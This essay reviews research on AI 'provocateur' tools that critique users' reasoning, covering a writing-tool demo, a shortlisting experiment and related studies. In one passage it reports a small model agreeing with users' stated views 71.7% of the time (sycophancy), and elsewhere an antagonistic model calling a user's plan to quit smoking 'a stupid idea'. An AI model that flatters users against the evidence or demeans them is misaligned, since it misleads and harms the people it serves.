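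Clara loads the industry report, an internal company report and the transcript of a meeting about the findings. When she opens the industry report, she sees an overview and a summary of each section. Sarkar calls these summaries "lenses" because she can adjust them to bring out what matters for her task. She picks the lens for consumers, then chooses a section to read in full.

As she reads, she highlights passages and makes notes, and provocations appear alongside the text. One is about a possible opportunity for the company, which she highlights and annotates. She also builds an outline of her argument by hand in a pane on the right, with links back to the source documents.

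The software, which has no chat box, then generates a draft from the outline. If Clara adds a heading to the outline, the software writes a paragraph for it. Another provocation appears in the outline, and she finds it useful but decides she does not need to address it. She can drag a paragraph to make it longer or shorter, and she previews one passage in different tones, from inspirational to practical, before choosing one. At certain points she writes the text herself, and the software offers counterarguments and alternatives and points out fallacies rather than finishing her sentences.

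Sarkar draws three principles from tools like this: the tools should preserve material engagement, offer productive resistance and scaffold metacognition. He does not define these terms in the talk, but the demonstration makes their meaning fairly clear.

Material engagement means working directly with the substance of a task. Clara reads the sections that matter and builds the argument herself. The lenses weaken this engagement a little because they influence what she chooses to read. If the report's warning about the cost of recycled plastic is in a section on suppliers, she may see no reason to read that section when she uses the consumer lens.

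Productive resistance is difficulty that improves the work, unlike the delays caused by a slow program. Here it comes from the provocations. Clara has to consider whether an objection is sound, while the software handles chores like resizing paragraphs. Sarkar describes her thinking as "cognitively effortful, but interactionally effortless".

Scaffolding metacognition means helping people plan and check their own thinking. The outline lets Clara see her whole argument and notice what is missing, and the choice of tones makes her decide what effect she wants. Sarkar also credits the provocations with keeping her "metacognitively engaged", so in practice the second and third principles overlap.

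Unlike the provocateur in the essay, which "does not complete your report", the prototype writes most of Clara's draft and criticises it too. This makes the idea more practical, since few people would give up an assistant that saves them hours for one that only finds fault. It also moves the emphasis from what the AI will not do to the order of the work, in which Clara reads and decides before the AI writes.

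Sarkar says that Clara has written the document herself. This is generous, since the software wrote many of the sentences, although the argument is hers. More importantly, nothing in the demonstration forces her to work this way. A hurried colleague could skim the summaries, type five headings and generate a proposal that looks much the same. The design makes careful work easier, but the user still has to want to do it.

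### Related ideas

Several other kinds of AI disagree with people, slow them down or help them check things. Suppose Clara writes that customers will pay more for recycled bottles.

An assistant that avoids sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and flatter users, would tell her if the evidence was against her, but could simply agree if it was on her side. A provocateur would look for a counterargument even then. Ordinary models don't yet reliably avoid sycophancy. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. Instructing it to put accuracy before agreement lowered this to 54.8%. It was also instructed not to be a contrarian, which a provocateur sometimes has to be.

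"Black hat" agents are more like provocateurs. The name comes from Edward de Bono's *Six Thinking Hats*, in which people take on different roles in a discussion and the black hat stands for caution and evaluation. Sarkar cites research in which chatbots with this role led to better ideas in design work. A black hat would warn Clara that customers may not pay. A provocateur could also suggest a different argument or point out an opportunity, as the provocation in the industry report does.

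Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024) go much further in *Antagonistic AI*, exploring systems that oppose their users and may be rude, dismissive or hostile. They distinguish three types of antagonism. Adversarial systems compete against the user, as in a game, argumentative ones attack the user's ideas, and personal ones attack the user's behaviour, appearance or character. One of their experiments, "Debbie Downer", harshly criticised every idea it received, and one of the researchers found it so helpful for brainstorming that they kept using it.

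Debbie Downer and the provocateur both argue with ideas whether or not the ideas are good. But Sarkar's provocations criticise the work in neutral language, while antagonistic AI may also insult Clara, perhaps to build resilience or provide catharsis. This can go badly wrong, as when a model in the experiments told one of the researchers that quitting smoking was "a stupid idea". Cai and colleagues therefore ask designers to obtain consent, consider the user's situation and state of mind, and frame the antagonism so that people understand its purpose. Consent matters for milder criticism too, because Sarkar's provocations appear without Clara asking for them, and people with a deadline might reasonably want to turn them off.

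At the 2025 workshop, a researcher named Cheung proposed an "ignorant co-learner", which challenges people by seeming to know less. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe it as deliberately "artificially ignorant" and say it creates moments of doubt, for example by presenting conflicting perspectives or drawing attention to uncertainty. It might show Clara two incompatible accounts of what customers want and leave her to sort them out. A provocation usually makes a definite objection, which is quicker to deal with but gives her less to work out for herself. Cheung ties the approach to educational goals, and it would probably be harder to justify in an office.

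Process-oriented support is a broader category. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, use the term for AI that helps people incrementally so that they can solve a problem themselves, in contrast to AI that offers a complete solution for them to accept, reject or edit. Such help need not involve criticism, so a tool that found the relevant sales figures for Clara would qualify. Her prototype is process-oriented while she reads and outlines. It becomes less so once it generates the draft, though she has settled the argument by then.

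Co-audit tools help people find and repair mistakes in AI output. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle in which a person writes a prompt, receives a response and then audits it against what they intended. If Clara's draft said that 80% of consumers would pay more, a co-audit tool could help her check the figure against the industry report. A provocation might be the question of whether people who say they would pay more actually do so in a shop. Sarkar and colleagues say that a clear error calls for help finding and fixing it rather than a provocation.

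The boundary is less clear in practice. Gordon and colleagues count a critique of a novel's shortcomings as a useful form of co-audit, and recognise that an audit may show the user's intention was mistaken. While confirming that the 80% figure is correct, Clara could notice that the survey covered only people who already bought recycled products.

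## Tests of provocations and the main objections

### The shortlisting experiment

In the most direct test of provocations, a January 2025 experiment, Drosos and colleagues tried their shortlisting tool on 24 spreadsheet users. All of them saw criteria that the AI suggested, and twelve also saw a provocation beside each criterion. In each group of twelve, six people shortlisted charities for grants, with the goal "Prioritize children", and six chose films for a "Family movie night of bad movies". Participants thought aloud while a researcher listened on a video call.

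Everyone doing the same task started with the same five criteria, such as an IMDb score below 5.0 for the films. They could edit a criterion, change its importance or add their own. When they applied one, a language model judged which spreadsheet rows met it. A row earned 1 point for each high-importance criterion it met, 0.66 for medium and 0.33 for low, and the rows with the most points formed the shortlist.

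The researchers tested whether provocations counteract mechanised convergence by comparing the final shortlists using a measure called rank-biased overlap. It averages the share of items that two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, with the most weight on the top of the list. Scores range from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists.

| Measure | With provocations | Without |
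|---|---|---|
| Similarity of charity lists (median) | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Similarity of film lists (median) | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| General reflection, out of 5 (median) | 3.31 | 3.59 |
| Reflection on working with AI, out of 5 (median) | 3.68 | 3.79 |
| Trust in the system, out of 7 (median) | 5.29 | 5.04 |
| Actions taken in the tool (total) | 155 | 152 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The lists were more varied with provocations in both tasks, as Sarkar would hope. But six people make only 15 pairs, and each person appears in five of them, so one unusual list could shift the median a lot.

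Drosos and colleagues attribute the lack of significant results partly to their small sample, which gave them only a 47% chance of detecting even a large effect on the questionnaires. That explanation is fair, but both reflection scores were slightly lower among people who saw provocations, so a larger study might have confirmed that difference instead of reversing it.

Some individual answers are more worrying. People who saw provocations agreed less with the statement "I considered the possibility that the AI suggestion could be wrong" (averaging 3.08 out of 5, against 4.08 for those who didn't see them, p = 0.039). They also agreed more that the system "provides security", and less with two statements about needing to understand the subject or the data. The researchers called the first result surprising and suggested that people may have relied too much on the provocations.

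These four results could be due to chance. Both groups answered 42 questions, so about two should differ at the 5% level by chance, and the paper reports no correction for this. The simplest correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.001, and none of the four results would meet it. Still, all four suggest that people felt the AI had already dealt with the difficulties, which is the opposite of the effect a provocateur is meant to have.

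The best evidence for provocations is what people said as they worked. One participant had assumed that a grant's impact grows in proportion to its size, and said a provocation helped to counter that bias. Another realised that newer charities had had no chance to build a track record. A third changed the weight they gave a film's Rotten Tomatoes score after reading in a provocation that the score came from critics. Drosos and colleagues found examples of every level of Bloom's taxonomy above simple recall, and reported only effects they did not see in the other group.

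This is recognisably critical thinking, and the link to the provocations is often clear. But the researchers could see which group each person was in, and they acknowledge having a stake in the result. They tried to compensate by looking for other explanations, and dropped many of their initial themes. They did not grade the shortlists, so nobody knows whether the extra thought led to better choices. The comparison group also had no additional text to read, so a neutral note beside each criterion might have prompted some of the same remarks.

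### The claims in the talk

Eight months later, Sarkar told the TEDAI audience, "You can demonstrably reintroduce critical thinking into AI-assisted workflows." The experiment supports this claim if he meant that provocations sometimes prompt critical thinking, but not if he meant that researchers had measured an increase. He also said that tools like the one he showed could "reverse the loss of creativity", but he concedes in his notes to the transcript that the increase in variety was not significant.

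The notes also cite older experiments that found clearer effects on narrower tasks. In the study by Danry and colleagues, questions from an AI worked better than explanations. A 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that "cognitive forcing functions" reduced overreliance. These features make people think before accepting an AI's answer, for example by having them commit to their own answer first. But both studies measured whether people caught mistakes, whereas Sarkar's argument is mainly about work that has no single correct answer.

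Sarkar cited a forthcoming study by Reicherts and colleagues to support his claim that such tools can help people remember what they read and write. He could link only to its preregistration, a public record of the researchers' plans made before they had results, so his audience could not check the claim. Sarkar's list of publications, last updated in September 2026, does not include the study, though Reicherts may have published it without him.

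In October 2026, a study that Sarkar co-wrote provided better evidence on memory. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 workers write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had extra controls that prompted them to specify their goals and break down the task before the AI wrote a draft. Nobody had these controls for the second brief.

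People who had used the controls wrote better briefs both times. They also gave the AI clearer goals in the second task, and there was some evidence that they remembered the topics better three days later. This study was much larger than the shortlisting experiment, and it measured the work itself. But the controls helped people plan and did not criticise anything, so the results support the principle of scaffolding metacognition more than they support provocations. Participants also wrote both briefs in one session, which is too short to show a lasting gain in skill.

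### Other systems that challenge people

Some workers say they want to be challenged. In *Will This Tool Ever Push Back or Challenge Me?*, Adavi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 employees of a global technology company as they tried a tool in which several AI agents, with roles such as designer and engineer, discussed a problem from the employee's work. One employee wondered, "would it ever go like that's a bad idea?" The tool probably would not, because the researchers had told the agents to build on one another's answers in the spirit of "yes, and".

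Adavi and colleagues, who include Sarkar, say their findings substantiate his slogan that AI should challenge, not obey. The findings do show that employees wanted AI to challenge them, but the study did not test the effects of doing so. The employees also trusted the agents most when the agents suggested solutions they were already considering, and wanted sources or explanations for unfamiliar ones. This suggests that people may like the idea of an AI that disagrees with them but be less receptive when it does.

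In *PERSPECTRA*, an independent team (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) asked 18 students and researchers to develop research proposals, once in an online forum where AI experts could rebut and question one another, and once in an ordinary group chat with AI agents. Participants made an average of 5.35 revisions with the forum and 2.19 with the group chat. A larger share of their messages also explored alternatives in the forum (12.5%, against 1.6%).

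The proposals also improved more in clarity and feasibility, according to GPT-5's scores, though the difference in overall improvement was not significant. Several participants liked the criticism, and one said, "I like the debating a lot". But the forum also let people choose which experts to consult, split the discussion into threads and view it as a map, so the arguments between agents may not have caused the gains.

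Two other tools used questions written for a particular field. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, Thomas Serban von Davier and colleagues look back on ArtBot and Privy. They tested ArtBot with 13 people, and two versions of Privy, one with AI and one without, with 12 people each. ArtBot might ask whether someone's reading of a painting changes once they know the artist made it during a revolution. Privy asks software developers about privacy risks in the products they are planning.

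Some users found the questions engaging, and others were frustrated because they wanted answers. The researchers think general prompts, such as "Why?", would have worked less well. They call this speculation because neither study included such prompts. Sarkar is not an author, but one of the researchers, Hao-Ping Lee, led the survey of critical thinking that Sarkar co-wrote.

Most of these systems ran on models that are now well out of date. Adavi and colleagues used GPT-4 in the summer of 2024, ArtBot used Llama 3, and Privy used GPT-4.1. Current models could probably write sharper criticism, but they make fewer obvious mistakes, so people may see less reason to read the criticism.

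### Friction and speed

Critics can reasonably object that people will resent software that slows them down. In the study by Kewenig and colleagues, people who had the planning controls rated the AI less helpful and more mentally demanding, even though they did better work. *Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) notes that people often describe designs that encourage active reasoning as harder to use and like them less. This is a serious problem for a commercial product, because people tend to choose the tool that feels more helpful.

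However, friction does not always put people off. Participants in the study by Liu and colleagues rated the forum no more mentally demanding than the group chat. People's reactions also depend on urgency. A participant in the shortlisting experiment said that provocations could annoy someone doing "a quick and dirty job" but would be "very useful for a large project".

Employers may still prefer speed. Sarkar replies that the aim is better thinking, but that people can sometimes have both speed and better thinking. He says that Clara, the fictional user in his demonstration, "probably worked faster" because of AI, but he gives no timings. The better briefs in the study by Kewenig and colleagues are a stronger argument, since employers also care about quality. But if workers underrate a tool that helps them, employers might have to insist that they use it, which would be awkward for Sarkar,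 who wants AI to increase people's agency.

### Ignoring provocations or trusting them too much

People may also stop reading provocations. Participants in the shortlisting experiment compared them to cookie notices and licence agreements, and one was "used to seeing fluff (warning) text and ignoring it". The design encouraged this comparison by putting a warning in a yellow box beside every criterion. Drosos and colleagues recommend making provocations less generic and presenting them as part of the tool. One participant suggested showing only those attached to important criteria. These ideas are sensible, but a tool that shows fewer provocations has to be good at judging which ones matter.

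The opposite danger is that people treat the provocations as a safety check and assume the AI has listed every risk. One participant worried about having to go back over the whole list "because of something the AI didn't ask me". Another said that provocations let them think less about how to structure the data, although the researchers observed this participant thinking about it more.

Provocations can also be wrong. Critical Inker, a writing tool, checks people's arguments for flaws and either marks them or displays questions that lead the writer to notice them. In a technical test, its model was right about whether one statement followed from another in 87 of 100 cases. With that error rate, a writer could easily end up changing an argument that was already sound.

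Participants in the shortlisting experiment wanted each provocation to point out its own shortcomings. This might help, but it would add text that people could ignore, and they would still have to decide which criticism to believe.

### Experts and novices

Experts may learn nothing from a provocation. One participant in the shortlisting experiment said that for people who knew the subject, provocations could be "just a reflection" of what they already thought. Experienced users of ArtBot and Privy sometimes found the questions condescending or redundant, while novices sometimes gave the systems too much authority. Provocations could therefore have the most influence on novices, who are least able to judge them.

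Von Davier and colleagues propose adapting provocations to the user's expertise. A beginner shortlisting charities might need an explanation of why a large grant could be wasteful, while an experienced grant-maker would need an objection specific to the applicants. None of these studies tested such a system, which would have to work out how much each user knew.

Experts may still need to be challenged. In their synthesis of the 2025 workshop, Tankelevitch and colleagues raise the possibility that long experience makes experts miss new approaches. An expert's irritation therefore doesn't show whether a provocation was useful. Still, a list of general limitations is unlikely to tell a specialist anything new.

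### What would count as failure

Sarkar counts a user's confident rejection of a provocation as a success. Drosos and colleagues go further, describing cases of "productive confusion", in which a provocation left people with more questions than before. They also say that provocations can work as "almost subconscious" aids to reflection even when people do not respond to them directly. Each of these things can happen, but together they let a supporter count almost any reaction as a success, whether the user accepts the provocation, rejects it, is confused by it or seems to ignore it.

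Drosos and colleagues also argue that questionnaires are poor at detecting critical thinking, and the earlier finding that people misjudge what AI does for them supports this. Most participants who saw provocations agreed that these had helped them think critically, but if people's reports are unreliable, this favourable result should count for as little as the unfavourable ones.

In a fairer test, researchers would define failure in advance. They could mix sound objections with irrelevant or false ones and see whether people can tell them apart. People who act on the good objections and reject the bad ones are thinking critically, unlike people who reject everything. Researchers could also ask independent judges to grade the finished work, then give people a similar task without provocations, as Kewenig and colleagues did with their planning controls. If the work was no better and people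 could not tell good objections from bad ones, the provocations would have failed, even if people liked them.

### Agents that work alone

A provocation only works if someone reads it. Clara sees the ones in Sarkar's demonstration because she reads the report and builds the outline herself. If she left an AI agent to write the whole proposal while she was away, she would have far fewer chances to reconsider her argument before it was finished. Kewenig and colleagues note that longer autonomous tasks also make people's initial instructions more important, because people have fewer opportunities to correct them.

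One answer is to challenge people before the agent starts. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a "plan mode" for an AI agent in Excel. The agent asks clarifying questions, then proposes a plan of up to seven short steps, which the user can edit. The user can also run part of the plan and check the results before continuing. In the researchers' example, a woman making a household budget deletes an irrelevant debt payments category before the agent builds anything.

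Twenty-four people used both plan mode and an ordinary agent, each running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They preferred plan mode and spent less effort refining its results, but Kumar and colleagues found no notable differences between the finished workbooks. All the researchers, including Sarkar, work for Microsoft, which has since added a plan mode to Excel's Copilot.

The study suggests that people will accept a pause before an agent starts work, and may even like it. But plan mode asks users only what they want, and a provocateur would also ask whether they should want it. For the household budget, it might ask what would happen if one earner lost their job. Users can also skip plan mode's questions, and the agent then makes its own assumptions and shows them in the plan. This avoids nagging, but someone in a hurry can approve a plan they have barely read.
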